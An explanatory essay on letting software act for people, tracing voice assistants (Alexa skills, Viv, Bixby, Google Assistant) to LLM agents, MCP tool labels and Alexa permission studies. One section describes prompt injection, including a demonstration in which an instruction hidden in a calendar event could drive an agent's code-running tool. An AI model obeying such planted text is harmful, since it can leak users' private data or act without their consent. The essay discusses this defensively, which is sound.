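# Letting software act for people: what the assistants before large language models showed

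## The assistants, how they worked and what became of them

A voice assistant is a program that takes a spoken request, matches it to something the program can do, and does it. Apple's Siri was the first to reach a mass audience, at the start of the 2010s. Over the next decade the companies that made these assistants connected them to shops, banks, taxi firms and household appliances. By 2018 a person could call a taxi or transfer money by speaking to a loudspeaker in the kitchen. When an operation changes something in the outside world, programmers call that change a side effect.

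Delegation here means that a person sets a task and its limits, and software acts within them. The authorization scope is the set of actions the user has allowed for a given task. Software that fails to do the task is annoying, but acting outside the scope can be worse, because it can cost the user money or send a message that nobody can take back.

A person might tell any of these systems, old or new, "Send my mother flowers for her birthday, for no more than $60." The user has specified the recipient, the occasion and the maximum price. The software still needs the mother's address and the date of her birthday, perhaps from a contact list and a calendar, as well as a florist and a card to charge. The user also hasn't said whether the $60 includes delivery and tax, or what to do if the cheapest decent bouquet costs $64. A human helper would ask, or would know the family well enough to guess.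 A designer has to decide in advance which of these gaps the software may fill by itself and when it must ask the user.

Designers first faced these decisions in the older assistants, which acted for users before large language models (programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language). They now face them again in agents, systems in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions with tools on a user's behalf.

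### From a spoken request to a ride

*Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the usual path of a request through an older assistant with an example in which the user says, "Alexa, ask Lyft for a ride." Alexa is the assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers, and Lyft is an American ride-hailing company that wrote a voice application for Alexa. Amazon calls such a third-party application a skill; Google called its version an action, and Samsung called its version a capsule.

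In the command "Alexa, ask Lyft for a ride", "Alexa" is the wake word. The speaker checks the sound around it only for that word until it detects it, then starts treating speech as a command. "Ask" is a trigger phrase, one of a handful that Amazon set, along with "open", "tell" and "start". "Lyft" is the invocation name, the name a user says to call a skill. It can differ from the skill's title in Amazon's store. *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a skill titled "Scryb" whose invocation name was "scribe". "For a ride" is the request itself.

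After detecting the wake word, the device records the command and sends it to Amazon's servers. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and the invocation name in the text determines which skill should get the request. Alexa then has to turn "for a ride" into an intent, a structured form of a request that the assistant can match to an operation. Lyft's developers had to write the intents beforehand and supply each one with sample utterances, which were sentence templates covering the ways a customer might ask. "For a ride" and "to get me a car" might both lead to the same ride intent. Amazon and Google provided some common intents ready-made, such as those for help and for stopping. As a shortcut, a developer could also define a single default intent that received everything the user said to the skill.

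Amazon's servers now pass the request on to Lyft's server, together with a timestamp and some data about the device. Zhang and colleagues describe a skill as essentially a web service that its developer hosts. It does not run on the loudspeaker, as an app runs on a phone, and it need not run on Amazon's machines. Lyft's server looks for a driver and sends back a text reply, Amazon's servers convert the text into speech, and the loudspeaker plays it: "The nearest Lyft driver is…"

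So the side effect, summoning a car, happened on computers that the assistant's maker did not control. Amazon reviewed each skill before publishing it, a step known as certification. After that, Amazon handled the requests to the developer's server and the replies from it, and the developer decided what the server did in between.

Users did not always choose which developer's service they used. Until April 2017, Kumar and colleagues report, Amazon customers had to enable a skill before using it, much as they would install an app. Amazon then dropped that requirement for many skills, so customers could start one just by saying its name. Some requests to Google's assistant didn't require a name at all. "Hey Google, will it rain tomorrow?" started a weather service the user had not mentioned.

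The spoken request doesn't identify which Lyft account to charge, so the user first has to link an account to Alexa. The user does this once, by selecting the Lyft skill in Alexa's companion app, then signing in and agreeing to the link on Lyft's own page, so Amazon never receives the password. Lyft then issues an access token, a credential that lets software use an account without knowing the password. Amazon stores the token and sends it with later requests for the Lyft skill, and Lyft's server uses it to find the customer and the payment card on file. Lyft can cancel the token or let it expire, and it can issue one that gives access to only part of the account. The token doesn't identify the speaker, so if a guest says "ask Lyft for a ride", the request carries the same token as it would for the owner.

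### The systems and their fates

Siri appeared as an iPhone app in February 2010 and could reserve a restaurant table or call a taxi through partner companies. Apple bought the firm behind it within months and built the assistant into the iPhone in October 2011. Apple has kept the name while reworking the software around large language models.

Amazon began selling the Echo in November 2014, at first only to invited customers, and opened Alexa to outside developers the following summer. By January 2018, an estimated 39 million American adults owned a smart speaker, most often an Echo, according to Kumar and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues counted 23,758 Alexa skills in November 2017, compared with 1,001 for Google's assistant. They also surveyed 156 owners of Amazon's and Google's speakers, who reported using 5.8 skills a week on average. The typical owner probably used fewer, because the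 survey included only people who had used skills before.

Amazon has since moved to Alexa+, a version of Alexa that runs on a large language model. After a limited release in 2025, Amazon opened it to everyone in Canada in June 2026 (Quintet, 2026, *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians*) and made it free to all American users of its Fire TV devices that August (Rao, 2026, *Amazon is upgrading Alexa Plus with new features*). It is unclear how many of the old skills still work under Alexa+. Amazon has recently focused on new ways for companies to connect. In July 2026 it announced support for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to outside tools (iClarified, 2026, *Amazon Unveils AI-Powered Smart Home Toolkit, MCP Integrations for Alexa+*). The same release included Amazon Wallet, which lets a customer pay for a booking by voice (Mehrotra, 2026, *Alexa+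 just quietly became way more useful*).

Three of Siri's creators, Dag Kittlaus, Adam Cheyer and Chris Brigham, built Viv after leaving Apple. Kittlaus first showed it in public in New York on May 9, 2016. He asked Viv to send a friend called Adam $20 for the previous night's drinks, and Viv completed the payment through Venmo, a payment service, according to Darrow (2016), in *The Makers of Siri Just Previewed 'Viv' and It's Scary Smart*. What was new was Viv's planner, which links separate operations into a sequence that reaches the user's goal. Samsung bought the company that October, and Viv never reached the public under its own name. Samsung's assistant Bixby first shipped in 2017 without Viv's technology but moved onto it in 2018, and outside developers could then write add-ons for Bixby, called capsules. Samsung still has Bixby, although its flagship phones have opened Google's Gemini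 by default since 2025.

Google launched Google Assistant in 2016 and that year let outside developers write voice applications for it, called Conversational Actions. In May 2018 it demonstrated Duplex, which phoned restaurants and hair salons and made bookings in a synthetic voice. A later offshoot of Duplex filled in forms on websites. Google closed the offshoot in December 2022, saying it would concentrate on the phone calls.

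Google ended the voice applications next, on June 13, 2023. It had given developers a year's warning, as Android Central's *Google to sunset Assistant's Conversational Actions* reported. Applications built purely as conversations stopped working for every user that day. Google kept App Actions, which let the assistant open functions inside Android apps, and the links to smart home devices, according to its *Conversational Actions sunset overview*.

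Google is replacing Google Assistant with Gemini, its assistant built around a language model. It had planned to do this in 2025 but postponed the change to 2026 (Li, 2026, *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android*). Google began removing Assistant from phones on September 4, 2026, and users who lose it cannot switch back. Phones too weak for Gemini, and users in regions where Google does not offer it, keep Assistant for now (Sharma, 2026, *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant*). Smart speakers and displays also still support Assistant.

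Google promises in its notice that Gemini can handle the same commands in more natural conversation. But Simons (2026), in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, cites Reddit users who found Assistant more reliable for controlling their homes and running routines. Simons adds that some Assistant commands worked offline, while the Gemini app has no offline commands. A few forum comments are weak evidence, but the complaint about reliability is plausible because software with a short list of fixed commands has fewer ways to misread a request like "turn off the lights".

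### What an agent does differently

The older assistants could do only what developers had defined. Siri and its rivals might cover weather, sports and about 20 other areas, according to Scientific American's *Move Over, Siri*, a pre-release account of Viv. Siri could report where the user's sister lived and what the weather was in Boston, but it could not answer "What's the weather where my sister lives?" because, as Cheyer explained, no human had programmed that combination.

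Skills lengthened the list of things an assistant could do, but developers still had to define each one in advance. Suppose a florist wrote an Alexa skill with an intent for ordering a bouquet and fields for the recipient and the delivery date. Without a field for a maximum price, the skill could not record the words "for no more than $60". It might fail to match the request or, worse, match the rest and drop the limit.

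Viv went further than the others because nobody had to write out each combination of operations by hand, but its planner could use only operations that developers had described to it. It also left the purchase to the user. When Kittlaus demonstrated "Send my mom a dozen roses", Viv listed options by price or rating, and he could complete the order with one more tap.

An agent gets the whole sentence about the flowers and interprets it. It can look up the birthday in a calendar, compare florists' websites, rule out a florist that can't deliver in time and fill in another's order form. No developer wrote that sequence of steps. The florists didn't have to write anything for the agent because it can use the same web pages as a human customer.

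This is far more useful, but it makes the authorization scope much harder to determine. If a skill's developer was honest, its intents listed everything it could do on request, and a reviewer could read that list in an afternoon. An agent with a web browser and a payment card has no such list. Agents also use tools with fixed operations, though, such as the new integrations for Alexa+. The developer still defines each of those operations, and the model decides when to use them and in what order.

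Consumer agents that can buy things were on general sale by late 2026. OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, as a feature of ChatGPT in September, at first only for subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2 it extended them to those paying $20. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts and services the user lets them access (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Their best-known rival, Meta's Muse, can also browse, choose and check out for a shopper. Most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*).

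Some merchants do not want agents shopping with them. A company that disliked Alexa could decline to write a skill, but an agent may try to buy from a shop that never agreed to deal with it. Amazon moved almost immediately to block Muse from shopping on its site, and in November 2026 United Airlines announced restrictions on agents that reach its systems directly or through travel agencies, according to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*.

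OpenAI introduced the wallet in that title on November 13 for American subscribers to the $100 plan. It pays without giving the agent the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). A Dot with the flower order could therefore find the bouquet and prepare the purchase, but the user would still see the total, compare it with the $60 and approve it with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely by setting spending limits, categories or time periods in advance. The user would then not be there to notice that the bouquet costs $64.

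## Choosing which actions the software may combine

Software that can look up an address, order a bouquet and charge a card can also send an expensive bouquet to the wrong house. A reviewer who examined the connections to the contact list, the florist's shop and the payment card one at a time would not spot this risk, and might approve each without much thought because all three are familiar. So a designer has to decide which operations the software may use and whether it may combine them in sequences that no person has checked.

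Viv is the best older system in which to study this, because its makers wanted it to produce sequences that no developer had planned.

### How Viv built a plan

Viv's engineers described their design in a family of patents, the earliest filed in 2013. *Dynamically evolving cognitive architecture system based on training by third-party developers* (Gabel, Brigham and Cheyer, 2017) describes a version in which outside developers also taught the system language, by labelling sample phrases with the things and operations each phrase referred to. Patents show what inventors wanted to protect, so the software Viv ran may have differed in places.

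The design uses concept objects and action objects. A concept object describes a type of thing, such as a restaurant, a phone number or a price. An action object describes one operation by listing the types it needs and the type it produces. For example, an action for booking a table needs a restaurant and a time, and it produces a reservation. A computer can check these types before it runs anything, so it can avoid giving a wine to an action that needs a phone number.

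Viv kept these objects in a graph, which is a set of points with arrows between them. Arrows lead from each concept to the actions that need it, and from each action to the concept it produces. Other arrows link related concepts. For example, a restaurant is a business, so the software can use a restaurant wherever an action needs a business. A business has a phone number, so the software can take the number from the business's record and pass it to an action that makes calls. The inventors thought a working graph could hold thousands or even millions of objects.

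Viv turned each request into an intent, which consisted of a goal and any values the user had supplied. For a request to call a particular pharmacy, the goal was a phone call, and the values were the type of business, its name and a postal code. The planner started with these pieces unconnected and added paths through the graph until every value led to the goal. The finished plan ran from the values to the goal without loops, so each action had its inputs by the time it ran.

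The inventors' main example is a user who wants a good wine to go with chicken parmesan. No company offered a service that went from a dish to a wine. But the graph held three actions that no one had written to work together. One took an item on a menu and listed its ingredients, another took ingredients and named a category of food, and another took a category of food and recommended a wine. The planner linked them:

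chicken parmesan → chicken, cheese and tomato sauce → chicken-based pasta dishes → a particular red wine

Three different developers could have written the three actions without any of them thinking about pairing wine with a menu item. That was the attraction for Viv's makers, who argued that if a developer added ten new operations, users would gain far more than ten new abilities.

The example also shows that the result can be wrong even when every type matches. The second action classified chicken parmesan as a pasta dish, although it is a breaded cutlet and the list of ingredients contains no pasta. The error hardly matters for a wine recommendation, but the planner had no way to detect it. It could check that it had a food category to pass on, but not whether the category was right.

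Several plans could usually achieve the goal of a request, so the planner had to choose among them. The simplest rule was to take the plan with the fewest steps. Gabel and colleagues' claims add other criteria, including the cost of the actions, their quality and the system's confidence in the developers' labels. None of these criteria measures how much damage a wrong step would do. For example, if two plans both lead to a bouquet but only the longer one checks the price, a planner that prefers short plans will skip the check.

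The same planner could also produce plans that involve other people. In another of the inventors' examples, the user enters only "lasagna" and "phone call", and the planner produces a plan to find someone who sells lasagna and call them. It handles this request the same way it handles the wine recommendation, even though this plan results in a call to a restaurant.

### Choices that the user never sees

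The next action in a plan often needs exactly one input when the previous action has produced several. If the wine plan continued to a purchase, for example, it would need a single shop. Viv could ask the user to choose, or it could use a strategy, a short script that a developer had written for that situation. Some strategies selected one candidate from several, and others supplied a missing value. Their stated purpose was to give an action the inputs it required without bothering the user.

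Viv's engineers said the system might pick the second-nearest wine shop because the user's past purchases suggested a favorite, or recommend the third-nearest because the bottle cost less there. Both choices are sensible, but a user who has guests arriving in 20 minutes probably wants the nearest shop.

Many of these choices would rest on guesses about the user. Under the design, one pizza order counted as evidence that the user liked pizza. If a phone was in the same place at 2 a.m. four nights in a row, the system would conclude that its owner lived there, which would be wrong for a nurse on night shifts. Viv would also use other people's answers to its questions to learn which questions it could stop asking. That works well for deciding whether "Japan" means a country or a town, but less well for anyone whose habits differ from the majority's.

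With each strategy, the user asks for a result and a script decides which of the possible results is good enough. How much harm a poor choice does depends on the next step in the plan. A strategy that picks the most recently used address does no harm when the address is used to sort a list of restaurants. But if the next step sends birthday flowers to the user's mother, and her last delivery went to her holiday rental, the flowers will go there and she won't get them. To find this problem, a reviewer has to know which actions can follow the strategy, as well as what the strategy does.

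Viv did sometimes interrupt the user. If someone asked for the status of a Southwest flight without giving a flight number, Viv would ask which flight, because the airline had too many to look up or display. But Viv decided whether to ask based on the number of candidates, so with only two, it might use a strategy to choose one without asking, even if the wrong choice would cost the user $200.

### What the 2016 demonstration established

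At Viv's first public demonstration, Kittlaus showed what the planner could do by asking whether it would be warmer than 70 degrees near the Golden Gate Bridge after 5 p.m. the next day. The request combines a place, a date, a time and a comparison with a forecast. Darrow reported that Kittlaus told the audience Viv had written a 44-step program for it in ten milliseconds. That time did not include running the program, which would also mean waiting for a weather service to reply.

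Nobody can review a 44-step program in the moment before it runs, and few users would want to. To control such a system, people have to decide beforehand which actions it may take and how it may combine them.

The bridge question had no side effects, so a mistake in any of the 44 steps would only have produced a wrong answer. A mistake in the $20 payment to Adam, shown on the same stage, could have sent money to the wrong person or in the wrong amount. The demonstration showed that Viv could turn a casual sentence into a completed transfer, but not what it would do if the user had two friends called Adam or if it misheard "fifteen" as "fifty".

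A staged demonstration cannot show how often a system fails. The presenter chooses the requests, has usually tried them beforehand, and has set up the accounts and contacts so that they work. Even without this preparation, a handful of successes is weak evidence. A system that fails on one request in ten will complete five in a row 59% of the time.

Long plans are also more likely to fail. If each step in a 44-step plan works 99% of the time and failures are independent, the whole plan works only about 64% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it works about 96% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because real failures are rarely independent and a good planner can recover from some of them (Viv's was supposed to revise its plans when a step failed). But they do explain why a system can work well in a demonstration and still fail often enough to be tiresome in everyday use.

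### How Bixby marked the actions that mattered

The graph described so far does not distinguish looking up a wine from buying one. Samsung's developers needed that distinction once Bixby moved onto Viv's technology. *How to Build a Samsung Bixby Capsule* introduced the new platform to outside developers soon after Samsung presented it at its annual conference.

Coyote Tracks, comparing Alexa with Bixby, calls Alexa's approach directive because the developer spells out what the skill should do, much as in an ordinary program. A Bixby developer instead described concepts and actions, and Bixby worked out the order in which to use them. Jovo's *Samsung Bixby Platform Integration*, the documentation for a toolkit for writing one voice application for several assistants, describes the result as an execution graph that fixes the order of operations for each request.

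Bixby chose the order in which actions ran, so each action had a type that indicated whether Bixby could use it freely. This type was separate from the types of the action's inputs and outputs. Search, Fetch, Calculation and Constructor were for actions without side effects, which look for things, retrieve them, compute a value or assemble a new object from parts. Samsung provided other types for transactions, such as placing or changing an order, and Bixby required the user's confirmation before completing one.

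This is a good arrangement because the platform decides about confirmation for every capsule, and the developer only has to describe each action honestly. But it depends on developers to do so, and Samsung chose a poor default for those who didn't. An action with no declared type counted as a Search, as Jovo confirms.

Suppose a florist's developer writes an action that orders a bouquet, and it works in testing, but the developer forgets to declare its type. Bixby then has an action that spends money but is labeled as a harmless lookup. Most obviously, Bixby may never ask the user to confirm the order.

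Two less obvious problems come from the way a planner works. A planner looks for any action that produces the type of thing it needs. If the user asks when flowers from this shop would arrive, and the ordering action is the only one that produces a delivery date, the planner could place an order to find out the date. A planner may also run harmless actions more than once, or run two alternatives and keep whichever works. Viv's engineers planned to do this with "Japan", looking it up both as a city and as a country. If an order were mislabelled as harmless, the planner could buy two bouquets.

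These are inferences from the rule and from Viv's published design. Samsung reviewed capsules before publishing them, so a reviewer might have caught the mistake. It would still have been better to treat an undeclared action as a transaction, or to refuse to run it. A developer who forgot the label would then see an unnecessary request for confirmation in the first test and fix it. Under Samsung's default, the action works, so the developer sees nothing wrong and the customer discovers the mistake.

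### The flower order as a typed plan

Below is one way to plan the $60 flower order using Bixby's action types. The type given to each action is illustrative and not taken from a real capsule.

| Action | What it needs | What it produces | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the recipient | "My mother", the contact list | A person with an address | Fetch |
| Find the date | The person, the calendar | A birthday | Fetch |
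| Find bouquets | The address, the date | A list of bouquets | Search |
| Work out the total | One bouquet, delivery, tax | A total price | Calculation |
| Prepare the order | The bouquet, address, date and total | A draft order | Constructor |
| **Place the order** | The draft order, a payment card | A receipt | **Transaction: commits the money** |

Only the step in the last row spends money, so if the designer can protect only one step, it should be that one. The software can repeat or abandon the first five any number of times. Apart from the private information that the lookups can reveal, the worst result is some wasted time and a few florists learning that somebody was looking.

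The table also omits a step between the third row and the fourth, where something has to choose one bouquet from the list. In Viv, a script called a strategy could have chosen the flowers for someone's mother.

Nothing in the table enforces the $60 limit. The types guarantee only that the total is a price, so a $58 bouquet with $9 delivery would pass through every row without an error. Adding the limit to the bouquet search helps only partly, because a florist's listed price often leaves out delivery.

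A designer can use the types to close this gap. The last action could require an "order within budget" instead of a draft order, and only the action that compares the total with the user's limit could produce one. A plan that skipped the comparison would then fail to reach the last action, however short or highly ranked it was. The same method works with agents, provided that ordinary software performs the comparison and the language model cannot produce an "order within budget" by itself.

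### The labels on today's tools

An agent gets its list of operations in a form similar to Viv's action objects. Under the Model Context Protocol, a program called a server offers a set of tools, and the application the user runs, called a client, makes them available to the model. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs it accepts.

The planner has changed. Viv's planner searched a graph for a path whose types matched. The current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them according to its own understanding of the request. The specification leaves the design of the user interface to each application. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but an application can ignore this recommendation and still comply.

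These choices affect a great deal of software. When it released that specification on July 28, 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. Many of those downloads are probably automated systems fetching the same package repeatedly, so the total is a poor measure of the number of users.

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added four labels for a tool's side effects. The tool's developer can set each label to true or false, or leave it out. The protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines the labels and gives the value a client should assume when one is missing.

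| Label | Question it answers | Assumption if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool only read, without changing anything? | No |
| destructiveHint | If it changes things, can it do more than add to them? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Does repeating a call with the same inputs have no further effect? | No |
| openWorldHint | Can it deal with an open-ended range of outside parties? | Yes |

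The defaults are the reverse of Bixby's, and rightly so. A client should assume that a tool with no labels may change things, may destroy something, may have further effects if run again, and may reach unknown outside parties. In practice the protection is uneven. Many servers ship without the labels, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious assumptions, as a March 2026 review of the labels acknowledged (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

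The labels fit the florist's ordering tool badly. It is not read-only, and repeating the call buys a second bouquet, but whether it is destructive is unclear. The definition contrasts destructive changes with ones that only add something, and an order adds a record to the florist's books and deletes nothing. The March review advises developers to mark additive operations as not destructive. If an honest florist followed that advice, a client that asked for confirmation only before destructive calls would allow the purchase without asking. One could also call the order destructive because it takes $60 from the user's bank account. Both readings are reasonable, so the label is ambiguous for purchases, and no other label covers spending money.

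A client can avoid this by asking the user to confirm every call that isn't read-only. This protects the flower order but produces many more confirmation requests, and users who see too many tend to stop reading them.

Another problem is that the tool's own developer vouches for its labels. When the labels were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a label it could not trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant in the discussion, wanted clients to ignore every label from an untrusted server, including the tool's display title. The group compromised by calling all the labels hints. Clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides which servers to trust.

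Most clients don't make much of that decision. They treat the fact that the user installed a server as proof of trust, Model Context Protocol found, which puts a company's internal tools on the same footing as something a user found on the internet that morning. The most common use of the labels is to trigger a confirmation, for instance before an agent deletes files. As of March 2026, no client let users filter tools by label or showed the labels when it asked for approval. The nearest thing in wide use was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users had switched on. (GitHub is the site where many programmers keep their code.)

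Apple puts the check in the operation itself. An iPhone app can offer operations to Siri through a framework called App Intents. The app's developer can make an operation stop partway and ask the user to confirm, or require the user to unlock the phone first. The assistant can't skip the request for confirmation, because it is part of the operation's own code. This makes it stronger than a hint, which a client can ignore. As with Bixby's types, though, the developer of a risky operation has to think of adding the protection.

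### When harmless tools make a dangerous set

Each of these labels describes a single tool, but the safety of a tool that searches the user's email depends on what else the agent can do.

In the best-known account of the problem, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, named three abilities that are dangerous in combination: reading private data, reading material that strangers can write, and sending information out. The danger comes from prompt injection, in which an agent reads a text, such as a web page or an email, and wrongly treats part of it as an instruction. An agent with all three abilities could follow an attacker's instruction to collect private data and send it to the attacker.

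Researchers have demonstrated this in a test with Google Calendar. They put a malicious instruction in the description of an event. An agent read it through a calendar tool and could carry it out through a second tool, which could run any code on the user's computer. *Model Context Protocol* identifies the code-running tool as the decisive part of the attack, and notes that it would be as dangerous if it were built into the application. The protocol makes combining tools more convenient. Users routinely mix tools from several servers in one session, and no single developer sees the whole set.

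The flower order meets all three of Willison's conditions. The agent reads the user's private contacts and calendar. It reads florists' websites, which anyone could have written. And it fills in an order form, which has a box for a gift message, on someone else's computer. Few people would call this errand high-risk, and the labels on the individual tools would not suggest that it is.

Some developers want clients to track the whole session. Once the agent has read something from outside, the client would treat the session as tainted and require approval for any action that could send data out. A company could go further and block tools that contact outside parties in any session that has touched private data. That would protect the user's calendar but also prevent the flower order, so a consumer product would probably have to ask the user for approval instead.

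Clients would need more informative labels to do this well. In March 2026, five proposals for such labels or closely related features were open. One, by engineers at GitHub and OpenAI, concerns how far to trust data and how sensitive the data is. A group with members from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and others is reviewing the proposals, but under Model Context Protocol's rules it can only recommend changes. New labels would still be claims by the tools' developers, as the protocol's guidance makes clear. Under that guidance, anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox, which restricts a program to certain files and addresses.

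### Closed lists against open tools

Should an agent, then, have a fixed list of operations or a browser and a free hand?

A person can review a fixed list of 20 actions, ask what harm each could do and remove those that aren't worth the risk. Software outside the model can then enforce the list by rejecting any call to an operation that isn't on it. If something goes wrong, an investigator has few actions to check. A fixed list also limits the harm from a misunderstanding or a malicious web page, which matters more the more often agents exceed their instructions.

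This argument is weaker than it looks, however, because a fixed list of actions can still produce outcomes that nobody has listed. Twenty actions can form 3.2 million different sequences of five steps. Requiring types to match would rule out most of them, but Viv's makers advertised the remaining sequences as the point of their product. And if one of the 20 actions runs any code the model writes, a reviewer who approves the list has approved nearly everything, however narrow the other 19 are.

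Supporters of open tools can point to the florist's skill, which had no field for a maximum price and so could drop the user's limit without warning. An agent using open tools at least receives that limit. It can also order from small florists who will never write an integration.

People who build autonomous agents mostly take this side. They think confirmations slow agents down and rely on sandboxes instead, while companies that deploy agents for their staff want more labels than the protocol has. The builders have a good case for an agent that writes software, because it can work on a copy of the code inside the sandbox and a person can check the result before using it. But a shopping agent has to contact an outside company and pay it, as in the flower order, so any sandbox that allows the errand also allows the most expensive mistake.

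Errands like this one are better handled with different rules for searching and buying. An agent can search florists' websites with open tools, because no fixed list would cover them all and a wasted search does little harm. It should place the order through a narrow operation that takes a merchant, a total and a limit, and refuses if the total exceeds the limit. ChatGPT Wallet already works partly this way, since the agent prepares a purchase but cannot complete it without the user.

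If a florist's checkout doesn't work with the narrow operation, the florist will lose the sale or the agent will have to hand the user a half-finished form. The narrow operation also doesn't make searching harmless, because an agent that reads strangers' web pages while it holds the user's contact list can still leak the contacts. The search needs only the mother's address and the date of her birthday from that list.

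## Granting access to accounts and personal data

The mother's address and birthday are two entries in a contact list, but users can rarely share just those two. They usually have to share the whole list or nothing. The platform's designer decides how finely users can divide access, how long access lasts and whether users can tell who will receive the data. Among the older assistants, researchers have studied these decisions most closely in Alexa.

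### What an Alexa skill could obtain

Customers signed in to Alexa with their Amazon accounts, so Amazon already held most of the personal details a skill might need. A developer requested them by choosing from a fixed list of permissions. By 2020 the list covered the customer's name, email address, mobile number, postal address, current location, shopping and to-do lists, reminders, notifications and payments through Amazon Pay. A developer who needed only a rough location could request the country and postal code instead of the full address.

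The skill's page in Amazon's store listed these permissions. When a customer enabled the skill, a prompt showed each one with a short description and a switch. For example, one switch gave the skill "the full postal address configured for your Alexa devices". Customers could refuse individual permissions, but Su, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *“Are you home alone?” “Yes”*, found the switches already on when the prompt appeared. Customers could not grant permissions by voice, as Zhang, Vardhan and colleagues explain in *Do Users Really Know Alexa?* (2023), and had to use a phone or a computer. Once the customer had agreed, the skill's server could fetch the data from Amazon without asking again.

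A few permissions were fairly narrow. A skill with permission to use reminders could access only the ones it had created, and the location permission applied only while the skill was in use. With Amazon Pay, the developer received the customer's name, email and shipping address but no card details. However, no prompt included the developer's reason for wanting the data or an option to share it just once.

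Account linking gave skills access to data and services that Amazon did not hold, such as a Lyft account or a Google calendar. The linked company designed the sign-in page and decided what the access token allowed, so explanations of what users were sharing varied. Zhang, Vardhan and colleagues found four skills that linked to Strava, an exercise-tracking service with more than 55 million users. On its sign-in page, Strava did not tell users which data the skill would receive or ask for their consent, and signing in completed the link. Strava stores its users' routes, which can reveal where they live because runners often start from home.

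The same researchers published a test skill called MapNav, which told users the distance between two places. It requested the device's address and a link to the user's Google account. With the token from that link, MapNav could fetch the user's full name and email address, neither of which it needed to calculate the distance. Nothing would have stopped a dishonest developer from passing the token to someone else.

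Amazon later improved the timing of these requests by making account linking optional. Previously, customers saw a sign-in page as soon as they enabled a skill with linking. After the change, they could use the parts of the skill that needed no account, and the skill could prompt them to link one when a request required it. A user who has just asked for a taxi can see why the skill needs a taxi account, but the link remains in place after the ride.

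### What changed in April 2017

From June 2016, customers could enable Alexa skills by saying a command like "Alexa, enable NBC News" as well as through the app, according to All Things Distributed's *New Ways to Discover and Use Alexa Skills* (2016). Amazon had good reason to drop the enabling step for many skills in April 2017, since looking up each skill in the app had tied customers to their phones, as Fortune (2017) pointed out.

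Letting customers start a skill by saying its name, without enabling it first, did not by itself give the skill any account data. The skill received no permissions by default, and if it needed any, it still had to send the customer to the app. But enabling a skill had taken many customers to its store page, which showed the developer's name and the permissions the skill needed. Customers could now start talking to an unknown company's server without having seen either.

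### Who users thought was asking

Zhang, Vardhan and colleagues surveyed 124 American Alexa users in 2020. They asked who had requested and used the permissions, and 71% said Amazon or Alexa. Nobody chose the correct answer, the third-party skill.

Only about 9% of respondents said they had read the descriptions in the permission prompt. Most understood familiar permissions, such as access to an address, but respondents correctly answered only 44% of the questions about permissions specific to Alexa, and 32% of those about reminders. Nearly half confused reminders with notifications.

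The participants came from an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and the study relied partly on their memories, so the exact percentages may not apply to all Alexa users. The wording of the question may also have confused some people. Even so, a permission prompt has failed at its main purpose if nobody in a group of this size knows who is asking. People who think Amazon wants an address it already has will sensibly agree.

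### Permissions that the service did not need

If an Alexa skill needs a customer's address, it should work differently without the address. Su and colleagues tested skills on this basis. Among the 33,744 they collected in August 2019, they found 338 that requested a name, address, email or phone number, and 277 of those still worked. They tried every command they could find for each skill, with and without the permissions, and repeated the tests over several months.

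Fifty-seven skills, about a fifth of those available, gave the same responses with or without the personal data they requested. Most had requested only an address. One of them gave the same reports on rainfall and drought in California and Nevada whether or not it had access to the customer's address. Another 11 skills were unclear cases. Nearly all of these were shopping skills that might have used the data to send coupons but had none to send during the tests.

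Identical responses show that customers who refused to share their data would have lost nothing the tests could detect. The developer might still have used the data in another way, such as sending advertisements to an address. The method also misses skills that use only some of the data they collect. A skill called Daddy Saturday suggested family outings and used the address to check the weather, but the researchers found no use for the email address and full name that it also requested.

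Amazon's review before publication did not prevent skills from requesting excessive personal data. Su and colleagues submitted a skill that requested nearly all of a customer's personal information and only read it back. They described it as an aid for elderly or forgetful people, and Amazon approved it. Google and Baidu approved joke-telling applications that requested the user's location. Google's permissions covered only names and locations, though, so a developer could get less data through them.

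### Skills that simply asked

Developers could also avoid the permission system altogether by having the skill say, "What's your phone number?"

Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, searched the descriptions of 58,725 skills in the American store, using data from January 2020, for signs that a skill collected protected data without requesting the required permission. They then tested the 358 most likely candidates and found 169 working skills that collected data this way, 166 of them by asking the user aloud. Locations and names were the most common, but 33 skills asked aloud for a phone number.

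This is a minimum, because the search could find only skills whose descriptions mentioned the data. In *SkillVet*, Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues tried 100 randomly chosen skills that used neither permissions nor account linking, to get a rough idea of how common the practice was. Twenty did not work, and three of the remaining 80 asked for personal information.

Many of these questions were probably innocent. Games and trivia were the largest group among the 169 skills, and a quiz may reasonably ask for a player's name. But Amazon required a privacy policy only from skills that requested most of the official permissions. Developers could avoid the requirement by having the skill ask aloud, and about 60% of the 169 skills had no link to a policy. Lentzsch and colleagues also submitted a test skill that asked for a phone number using Amazon's own data type for phone numbers, and Amazon approved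 it.

After April 2017, a customer could start an Alexa skill by name, hear a question in Alexa's voice, and give a phone number to a developer they didn't know without seeing a permission prompt.

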